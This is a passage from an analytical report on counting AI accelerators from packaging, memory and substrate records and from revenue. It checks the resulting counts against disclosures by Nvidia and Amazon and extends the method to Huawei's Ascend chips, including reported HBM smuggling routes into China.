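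maximum accelerators = (opening stock + new supply) × yield ÷ units in one accelerator

Production cannot exceed the lowest result across all the components. The table gives an invented example for one quarter of B300 production, assuming that every package works.

| Component | New supply | Opening stock | Needed for one B300 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2.4 million | 0.4 million | 2 | 1.4 million |
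| Packaging capacity | 1.2 million packages | None | 1 | 1.2 million |
| HBM stacks | 8 million | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.1 million |
| Substrates | 1 million | 0.25 million | 1 | 1.25 million |

HBM is the scarcest component here, so the limit is 1.1 million accelerators. An analyst who ignored opening stocks would underestimate it at 1 million. Packaging capacity has no opening stock because a company can't save unused machine time for the next quarter.

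Actual production could be well below the limit, for example if orders fall or the company saves some memory for later. But the record of the scarcest component is usually the best one to count from, because companies tend to use most of what they can get. The record of a plentiful component gives only a loose upper limit.

The scarcest component also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used nearly all CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 but only around two-thirds of the HBM supply. A year later, they used 97 percent of the HBM and a smaller share of CoWoS. It is therefore better to base a count for late 2024 on packaging and one for late 2025 on memory.

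It is less clear which component was scarcest in 2026, since there were reports of shortages in logic wafers, packaging and substrates. Even within substrate production, the bottleneck was moving from materials to equipment by September, according to *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026). An analyst who isn't sure should calculate how many accelerators the supply of each component allows and use the lowest number.

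Scarcity can also increase stocks, because buyers order early when they fear a shortage. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's statement that it was adding to inventory and placing orders to secure components with long delivery times. Stocks of the scarcest component may therefore need the most careful checking.

### When do the three records share the same errors?

If packaging, memory and substrate records all lead to about the same number of accelerators, that number is more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on whether the three counts could share an error. Suppose each count has a typical error of 10 percent. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 6 percent if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 10 percent if all three counts have the same error.

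Epoch AI's supply estimates come from fairly separate sources, so a mistake about Micron's share of the HBM market would not affect the estimate of CoWoS capacity.

Epoch AI's estimates of how much the designers used are much more closely linked, because they all start from the same chip sales. It also uses the same eight-week delay for HBM and CoWoS, so if the real delay is longer, both estimates will put some components in the wrong quarter.

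Counts from interposers and from memory can share an error even when the supply figures are independent, because the analyst has to adjust both for the same failed packages. If the true packaging yield is 85 percent and the analyst assumes 95, both counts will be 12 percent too high and will still agree with each other. A count from substrates would avoid part of this error if TSMC found most of the faulty packages before mounting them on substrates.

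Forecasts are less independent than records of past deliveries. TSMC, SK hynix and Ibiden all plan new capacity partly around what customers such as Nvidia expect to need. If Nvidia overestimates its needs, forecasts for all three components may be too high. News reports that look like separate evidence can also share a source. TrendForce's articles on Nittobo, for instance, draw heavily on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

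An inspector with company records has a better chance of finding independent evidence, because a mistake in SK hynix's shipping records should not affect Ibiden's. But Nvidia may buy memory and substrates itself and send them to the packaging company. If the packaging company copies the quantities from Nvidia's delivery notes, its records will contain any mistakes in those notes. The inspector would need to check whether each company did its own count of the parts.

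## How close do these counts come to disclosed figures?

Nvidia disclosed a total for some of its accelerators in October 2025, and Amazon did the same in February 2026. Both companies gave round numbers and neither explained exactly what it had counted, but the totals are the best public checks on outside estimates. Google and AMD have published no comparable totals, so analysts can only compare one estimate with another for those companies.

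### Counting from revenue

The main rival to counting components is to count from sales:

chips sold = revenue from the chips ÷ average price

Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia, whose data-center computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 4 percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, Nvidia said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year.

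Prices are harder to find because Nvidia doesn't publish them. It also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300.

The method needs more assumptions for the other designers. AMD said its Instinct accelerators earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports them together with server processors. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year, about 65 to 70 percent of it from custom accelerators. After subtracting about $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

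To get a price per TPU, Epoch AI estimates what each one costs Broadcom to make and adds a profit margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Epoch AI's range for margins runs from 50 to 65 percent. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the low end and about $2,860 at the high end, so the same spending would buy 43 percent more chips at the lower price.

Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centers and rents out their computing power. Because it doesn't sell the chips, analysts can't estimate how many there are by dividing sales revenue by price, and have had to count them in other ways.

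### Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips

In its results for the end of 2025, Amazon (2026) wrote that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* reports that the company said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI nonetheless uses 1.4 million as its best estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10 percent.

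A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, 1.8 times as high. It based that estimate mainly on two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimates that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's data center counts gave a good minimum for the number of Trainium2s but a poor estimate of the total, because it is hard to estimate how many were elsewhere. Epoch AI's current published calculation assumes that the two campuses have 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic uses 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2s, so the campuses held between 42 and 77 percent of the total. This gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. For Amazon's figure to be right, the campuses must have held about 74 percent,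 close to the top of the 42 to 77 percent range.

A forecast based on packaging data came much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI reports that the bank worked from CoWoS wafer allocations. A SemiAnalysis chart suggests that Amazon's suppliers made about a quarter as many Trainium2s in 2024 as in 2025. That would add 275,000 for 2024, bringing the total to almost 1.4 million.

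The match is slightly worse after allowing for the eight weeks between packaging and sale. Chips that had arrived by February 5 would have entered packaging by about December 11. At Epoch AI's estimated production rate, about 90,000 more would have entered packaging in the rest of December. Excluding these chips lowers the forecast to about 1.3 million, 8 percent below Amazon's figure.

This is only one success, and the same forecast did badly for other designers. *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives the forecast's wafer figures. Morgan Stanley published new estimates for 2025 after the year had ended, in *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026).

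| Wafers for 2025 | Forecast in February 2025 | Estimate in May 2026 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 535,000 | 425,000 | 26% too high |
| Google (later figure is for Broadcom) | 85,000 | 85,000 | None |
| Amazon | 46,000 | 65,000 | 29% too low |
| AMD | About 21,000 | 60,000 | About 66% too low |
| All customers | 688,000 | 690,000 | Less than 1% |

The AMD forecast is 3 percent of the total, the share that Tom's Hardware gives. The article does not specify whether the wafers were for logic or CoWoS, but the total nearly matches Morgan Stanley's later figure for CoWoS. The later figures are also estimates, so the table shows how much the bank revised its forecasts rather than their true error.

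The Trainium2 forecast may have been right because it assumed too few wafers and too many chips per wafer, and the two errors canceled out. Morgan Stanley assigned 30,000 of Amazon's 46,000 wafers to Trainium2 and the rest to its successor, Trainium3. Making 1.1 million chips from 30,000 wafers would require 37 chips per wafer. By May 2026, the bank thought Amazon had used 65,000 wafers in 2025. If nearly all of them were for Trainium2, 37 chips per wafer would give 2.4 million chips in 2025 alone, far more than Amazon disclosed.

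Epoch AI's component data suggest fewer chips per wafer than Morgan Stanley assumed. Its totals leave about 44,000 CoWoS wafers for Amazon in 2025, and its production estimates imply about 1.2 million chips from them, or 27 per wafer. At that rate, Morgan Stanley's 30,000 wafers would have made only about 800,000 chips. Its forecast of 1.1 million chips was close to the truth, but it probably assumed too few wafers and too many chips per wafer.

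### Nvidia's 7 million GPUs

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech in Washington, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwells so far and 4 million Hoppers over that family's whole life. Both figures exclude China. Huang also said that each Blackwell package has two GPUs, so the 6 million figure counts logic dies and corresponds to 3 million accelerators.

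Anyone who missed that remark would have doubled the Blackwell count. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeats the 6 million figure without converting it and misprints the Hopper total as 4 billion.

Here is how Epoch AI's revenue model compares with the disclosure:

| Accelerators through October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
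| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The combined total looks very accurate because the errors for the two families offset each other. Rounding also makes the exact errors uncertain. If Huang rounded to the nearest million dies, the number of Blackwell packages could be from 2.75 to 3.25 million, and Epoch AI's estimate would be 8 to 22 percent too low.

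Epoch AI's Hopper count is not fully independent of Nvidia's disclosure, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to what Huang disclosed. According to CRN, Nvidia put its Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per chip. Dividing Epoch AI's own revenue estimate of about $126 billion by that price would give 5 million chips, 26 percent too many. Epoch AI used an average price closer to $30,000, which lowered the count to 4.3 million.

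The Blackwell error could come entirely from price. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, the 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s it estimated would have cost about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. The same total spread over 3 million chips is about $33,000 each. Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed, or that its Blackwell price estimates are slightly too high. Epoch AI may also have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

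### Did packaging forecasts do better for Nvidia?

The forecasts from before Huang's speech cover slightly different chips and dates from the disclosed figures, so scoring them requires some adjustment. Early in 2025, TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia had secured more than 70 percent of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity. The report included a forecast that Blackwell shipments would grow by more than 20 percent each quarter and pass 2 million for the year.

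With 20 percent growth, a year's total of 2 million would mean about 1.6 million by the end of October. Nvidia's early Blackwell revenue suggests that it had also shipped about 200,000 in late 2024. The combined 1.8 million is 40 percent below Nvidia's figure. "More than 2 million" was only a minimum, though, and the article may not have calculated shipments from packaging capacity.

Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast, which is more clearly about packaging, assigned 220,000 wafers to the B200. If TSMC used them evenly through the year, about 147,000 would have entered packaging by the start of September, early enough for the chips to ship by late October. At 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 80 to 95 percent, those wafers would produce 1.9 to 2.2 million B200s. Adding about 300,000 Blackwells from late 2024 gives 2.2 to 2.5 million, which is 16 to 27 percent below the disclosed figure.

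That count leaves out the B300, because Tom's Hardware gives no separate wafer figure for it. Epoch AI estimates that B300s made up more than a third of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October. Including them would raise the count, possibly above 3 million. The forecast therefore doesn't show that estimating from packaging works better than estimating from revenue for Nvidia. Its total for Nvidia was also far above later estimates.

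Huang's speech does support one part of the packaging calculation. According to a video in the speech, TSMC attaches 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks to each interposer wafer. Each accelerator has two dies and eight stacks, so both numbers give 16 packages per wafer, the same as the estimate from geometry.

Chan and colleagues use 14 packages per wafer for the B300 and 27 for the H200, compared with 16 and 29 calculated from geometry. They multiply these figures by the number of wafers without a separate step for yield, so the figures may already exclude packages that fail. An analyst who then applied a packaging yield could subtract the same failures twice.

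Some of Nvidia's figures are unsuitable for testing these counts. In March 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, Huang's slides showed that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs to the four largest US cloud companies that year. That cannot be the number of accelerators delivered, because Nvidia had shipped only 3 million to all its customers outside China by October. If Nvidia was counting dies, the figure would equal 1.8 million packages, which is still far too many for Blackwell's revenue at the time. The figure probably included orders that Nvidia had not yet filled.

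### Do analysts agree because they are right?

For most designers and years, the only test is to compare analysts' estimates with each other. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS wafers from chip sales, while the banks rely more on what they hear from suppliers. The JPMorgan figures here come from Epoch AI's own comparison.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JPMorgan | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |
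| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | – | 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 68,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 85,000 |

The banks' figures in the Google rows are for Broadcom, so they may include chips for Meta. Another firm, Global Semi Research, puts Google's own use in 2025 at about 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure.

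The three estimates for Nvidia in 2024 are within 7 percent of each other. This agreement is useful evidence because an error in Nvidia's chip prices would affect Epoch AI's figure but not a bank's survey of suppliers. However, JPMorgan doesn't publish its method, so it may also have adjusted its wafer figures to fit Nvidia's revenue.

Some of the other estimates that agree are less independent than they appear. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 8.6 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and Google 13 percent, close to the 8 and 13 percent given by the industry site SemiWiki. But Epoch AI took its capacity figures partly from SemiWiki, so both estimates could share an error in total capacity. Epoch AI also relies on banks and research firms for many of its chip prices, and it checked its estimate of Google's spending against other analysts' figures.

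TrendForce expected Nvidia to account for more than 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2025 (*CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand*, 2025). Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of supply at 58.5 percent. The two measures are similar but not identical, since demand can exceed supply and some capacity can stand idle.

TrendForce also provides a comparison for memory:

| Share of HBM by value, 2025 | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
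|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |

TrendForce's figure for AMD is three percentage points above Epoch AI's, which makes it more than 40 percent higher. Its figure for Amazon is a third higher. If both firms assumed the same memory price and the same amount of memory per chip, their chip counts would differ by the same proportions. Close agreement on Nvidia doesn't make the estimates for smaller designers reliable.

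Analysts who survey the same suppliers can also repeat the same mistake. TrendForce reported in March 2025 that TSMC was adjusting its CoWoS capacity because customers had booked too much. Around the same time, according to Wccftech, the bank Nomura thought Nvidia might cut its 2025 CoWoS-S orders by up to 80 percent because demand for Hopper was weakening. Several banks could have heard about the original bookings and reached the same estimate, counting chips that TSMC never made.

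### Chips that were made but not sold

Packaging and revenue counts measure different things, so even two perfect counts would usually disagree:

working accelerators packaged = accelerators sold + increase in unsold stock

Unsold stock here includes chips that have been packaged but are still in later steps, and chips the company has written off.

The clearest example is the H20s that Nvidia wrote off after the export restrictions of April 2025. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion write-off by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Press reports gave the same range, which is a rare outside check on Epoch AI's cost estimates.

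Epoch AI assumes that more than half of these H20s were finished in March and April 2025. Most would have entered packaging between December and February, so TSMC's records would have shown them before the restrictions took effect.

A write-off isn't always final. AMD wrote off $800 million of MI308X chips in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, after it received export licenses and sold some of them. An analyst who counted the chips as unsold production and then added the later sales would count the sold chips twice, so Epoch AI removes those sales from its production estimate.

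Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s are a larger stock. Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia had finished 82 percent of them, about 570,000 chips, by the end of September 2025. Those 570,000 would have been in TSMC's packaging records but not in Huang's October total, so even a perfect packaging count of H100s and H200s outside China would have exceeded his 4 million by about 14 percent.

The gap would be much wider if the packaging records didn't separate the H20, which is also a Hopper chip. Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, according to analysts whom Reuters cited. Its H20 revenue in the spring of 2025 suggests another 400,000. Including these, the written-off H20s and the unsold H200s, a packaging count would total at least 6.6 million Hoppers, even without the H800s that Nvidia sold to China in 2023.

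By January 2026, Nvidia also had many unsold Blackwells. It had $8.8 billion of finished products in stock, of which the 700,000 H200s would have cost about $2.4 billion to make. Epoch AI treats the rest as Blackwells. At roughly $7,400 each, based on its cost estimates, that would be about 860,000 chips. If 20 to 30 percent of the $8.8 billion was other products, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, the number would be closer to 600,000.

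Nvidia's unfinished products were worth another $8.8 billion. If three-quarters of that was for data-center chips, and 70 percent of those had reached packaging, that adds about 600,000 accelerators. Including the H200s, Nvidia had roughly 2 million accelerators that packaging records would include and sales figures would not. The estimate is very rough because an unfinished chip may be recorded at less than its full cost.

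An inspector could replace these guesses with a stock count. TSMC's packaging output, minus Nvidia's shipments and write-offs, should equal the growth in stock at Nvidia and its contractors. If the stock grew by less than that, some accelerators would have left without a record of sale. Revenue figures would not show this, because they exclude unreported sales.

### How large is the error for each designer?

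Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 percent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the middle estimate. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. The disclosures support that order, although two tests are too few to calculate a precise error rate. The ranges below are judgments of how far off an outside analyst's estimate for a past year could be.

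| Designer | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all chips | Up to about 15% | Epoch AI's combined total was close to the disclosure, and wafer estimates for 2025 differ by 13% |
| Nvidia, one family | Up to about 25% | Epoch AI's Blackwell count was 15% too low, or as much as 22% after allowing for rounding |
| AMD | A factor of about 1.5 | No disclosed total, and TrendForce's HBM share is over 40% higher than Epoch AI's |
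| Google | A factor of about 1.5 | No disclosed total, uncertain profit margins, and wafer estimates for 2024 that differ by up to 37% |
| Amazon, without a disclosure | A factor of about 2 | Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed total |
| Amazon's Trainium2, with the disclosure | About 10% | Only the date and the meaning of "landed" are uncertain |

The highest estimate of AMD's wafers for 2025 is only 15 percent above the lowest. But no disclosed figure is available to check these estimates against, and the Trainium2 forecast shows that analysts can disagree much more about wafers than about chips. Estimates for Amazon's older chips are much less certain than those for Trainium2. Epoch AI's estimates of how many Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million.

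Forecasts need wider ranges than counts of past production. An undated article from GMT8 Press reports that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use 510,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, enough for about 5.4 million chips. By May 2026, Chan and colleagues at the bank had raised the figure to 875,000 wafers, including enough for about 9.6 million accelerators.

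## Do the records work for China?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells accelerators under the name Ascend but does not publish how many it makes. Memory records give a good estimate for 2025, when most Ascends contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. They give a weaker estimate for 2026 because half of that year's chips probably have no HBM, and Huawei has not said who makes the memory in its most advanced model.

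### How many logic dies did Huawei have?

Two models made up most of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. The 910B has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of HBM, while the newer 910C has two of the same dies and 128 gigabytes. American export rules bar TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, so Huawei bought them through another company, Sophgo. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers and got 2.9 million dies. That would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

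The price and the number of dies are consistent. Each die is about 665 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. If every die worked, 2.9 million would take about 36,000 wafers, at just under $14,000 each. Some dies must have failed, so the real number of wafers was higher and the price of each lower. A price in that range is plausible for TSMC's 7-nanometer process, since Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a wafer from the much newer 3-nanometer process.

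TrendForce reports a lower figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose sources said TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs.

Even an exact number of dies would leave the number of accelerators uncertain. If every package worked, 2.9 million dies could become 2.9 million 910Bs, 1.45 million 910Cs or any mixture of the two.

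SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Ascend dies on the same lines as phone processors, which adds to the uncertainty. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. They think Ascend dies used a fairly small share of it.

A small error in that share would change the count a lot. If a wafer holds 80 dies and 30 percent of them work, each percentage point of SMIC's capacity would produce about 130,000 good dies a year, enough for 65,000 910Cs. An analyst who assumed a 10 percent share when the true share was 5 percent would count 325,000 too many 910Cs.

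### How much memory did it have?

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks, and the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million.

A 910C has eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if every package worked. With the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the number falls to 1.3 million.

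These supplies can be compared with what Huawei needed. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. For the table, the rest of the 2025 chips are assumed to be 910Bs.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In chips shipped in 2024 | 0.5 to 0.8 million | 2.0 to 3.0 million |
| In chips shipped in 2025 | 1.5 million | 5.8 million |
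| Needed for both years, with an 80% packaging yield | 2.5 to 2.8 million | 9.8 to 11.1 million |
| Supply | 2.9 million from TSMC, plus SMIC's output | 13 million for all of China |

TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years. Memory was tighter, because other Chinese designers also bought some of the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, about what it needed for the two years.

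Neither total explains why Huawei made only 507,000 chips in 2024, since it must have ended that year with plenty of dies and stacks. Packaging capacity may have limited production, or many of them may have arrived too late to use.

The limit in 2025 was more clearly memory. Patel and colleagues say that China had enough dies to make many more Ascends but not enough HBM, and they expected memory to remain the limit in 2026.

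| Year | Chips the dies would allow | Chips the HBM would allow | Estimated or forecast output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than Huawei made | More than Huawei made | 507,000 |
| 2025 | 1.2 to 1.5 million | About 805,000 | 805,000 |
| 2026, as forecast in September 2025 | More than 5 million | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 300,000 |

The range for 2025 comes from two statements in the same article. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei could make 1.175 million Ascends if it had enough HBM for all its dies. They also expect SMIC alone to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

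Counting dies would have overstated the number of AI accelerators in 2025 by 46 to 86 percent. Exact records from SMIC would not have fixed this, because many of the dies still lacked high-bandwidth memory.

### Why do estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, almost the same as the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues. Both figures cover the 910B and 910C and include chips with TSMC dies. The two estimates are probably not independent, since both groups also put the stockpile at 13 million stacks.

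Bernstein estimated 700,000. The gap between that and 805,000 is about seven weeks of production, so a different assumption about how long finished chips take to reach customers could explain much of it. A lower packaging yield could too.

The figure of 200,000 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was estimating production capacity, and the figure may have covered only chips made entirely in China. If so, it could be compatible with a total of 800,000, because all the other chips could have used dies made by TSMC.

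If 200,000 is meant to count every Ascend chip, it is hard to reconcile with the memory figures. At an 80 percent yield, 200,000 910Cs would use 2 million stacks. Allowing for the stacks used in 2024 production, Huawei would have finished 2025 with around 5 million left, enough for another 500,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000 as "significantly off the mark".

The disagreement about SMIC is larger. If the Commerce Department meant chips with SMIC dies, it expected at most 400,000 such dies to become accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies. An analyst counting memory does not need to know which estimate is right, as long as dies were not the scarcer component.

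### Where does the memory for 2026 come from?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The estimate has four parts, each based on a different kind of evidence.

| Model | Number | Source of memory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese memory that is not HBM | A press report of Huawei's plans |
| 910C | 430,000 | The stockpile, which smuggled HBM helped to preserve | Stacks bought minus stacks used |
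| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Estimates of wafers and yields |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | The revenue of two distributors |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's input. This stage needs less memory bandwidth, so slower memory hurts performance less.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. It points to a picture, apparently of the chip, in which the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was already making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of these chips by early 2026.

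Huawei instead says, according to Reuters, that both models use its own kinds of HBM, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but it hasn't explained where or how they are made. Epoch AI's explanation is more plausible. The 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes of memory, equal to 6 million stacks of the kind used in the 910C, which is three times as many as Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in the whole year. If Epoch AI is right, a count based on HBM would miss half of Huawei's 2026 output.

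The 910C figure depends on how much of the stockpile was left. Epoch AI starts with Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and subtracts those Huawei used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. At an 80 percent yield, those chips took 7.6 million stacks. The other 2.8 million would make 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

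Epoch AI's starting figure of 13 million stacks may be too high. It treats them all as a stockpile that Chinese companies built up in the last few months of 2024. Patel and colleagues appear to include Samsung's earlier deliveries in the same total, and Huawei would have used some of those before then. Their figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.3 million Ascends, about 400,000 more than Epoch AI subtracts. If the extra chips were 910Bs with memory from the same 13 million stacks, they used another 2 million stacks, leaving only 800,000, enough for 80,000 910Cs. This would lower Epoch AI's total for 2026 from 1.5 million to 1.3 million.

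Epoch AI notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei expected to ship in 2026, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

### Was the forecast of a memory limit wrong?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They thought it could not make even a million without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

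Epoch AI's estimate is five times as high, mostly because it includes chips that the forecast left out. Of these, 750,000 are 950PRs, which Patel and colleagues did not anticipate. They had mentioned LPDDR but considered it unsuitable for the leading language models. Another 430,000 chips depend on a stockpile that was forecast to run out by the end of 2025. The last 80,000 use smuggled memory, which the forecast excluded.

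The two estimates of the number of chips with Chinese HBM are close, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000, but they differ more on the amount of memory. The 950DT needs less memory than the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that the 2026 version of the 950DT has four stacks of 24 gigabytes, or 96 gigabytes in total. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips would contain 23 million gigabytes, compared with 32 million in the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT.

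The forecast was roughly right about HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Ascends with HBM falls from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026. HBM did limit those chips, but Huawei got around the limit by designing a chip that could use other memory. An analyst who estimates chip output from the supply of the scarcest component therefore has to check whether the designer has found a substitute.

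Counting chips also overstates Huawei's growth relative to Nvidia. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

### How much HBM do smugglers bring in?

American rules ban exporting HBM on its own to China but judge a packaged chip by its processor's performance. Smugglers have used this difference. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described one such route. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sent HBM to Faraday, a chip design company, and the Taiwanese firm SPIL packaged it with a cheap 16-nanometer processor. Buyers in China could then melt the solder and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the companies used weak solder to make this easier.

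By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. Other routes seem to have stayed open. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the technology publication The Information, which interviewed smugglers and Huawei customers. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to processors too weak for any data center. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops then remove the memory, and many stacks crack or warp.

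This kind of smuggling can mislead an inspector even when company records are accurate. Samsung would correctly record a sale to a distributor, and the packaging firm would correctly record a finished package with HBM. An inspector who counted that package as an accelerator would be wrong, and might count the same memory again after Huawei put it in an Ascend. To avoid this, the inspector would need to know which processor was in each package and who was using it.

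Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday. It treats revenue above the usual level as coming from smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80 percent of the memory goes to Huawei. The result for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

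One reason for caution is that the assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may be too low. If the distributors charged $30, the same revenue would mean half as much memory, enough for only 40,000 chips. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $170 per gigabyte. The distributors presumably received much less than that, because the final price also has to cover the smugglers' profits and the broken stacks.

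Distributor revenue also doesn't cover routes that bypass those distributors. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, write that some Chinese companies still get HBM3 through foreign offices or partner companies in other countries. Nobody has published a reliable total for the smuggling, and Stan notes that The Information could not establish its full extent.

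### Can CXMT make enough HBM?

Reports about Chinese HBM have disagreed for years. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that CXMT had started mass production about two years before the expected date of 2026. But in April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT was still a year away from making a reasonable amount of HBM.

CXMT's accounts, published because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, support the slower timeline. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM and LPDDR made up about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion. Even if the remaining $86 million or so all came from HBM, at $12 per gigabyte CXMT would have sold only about 7 million gigabytes. That is enough for 56,000 910Cs before packaging losses, so any mass production that had begun by then was small.

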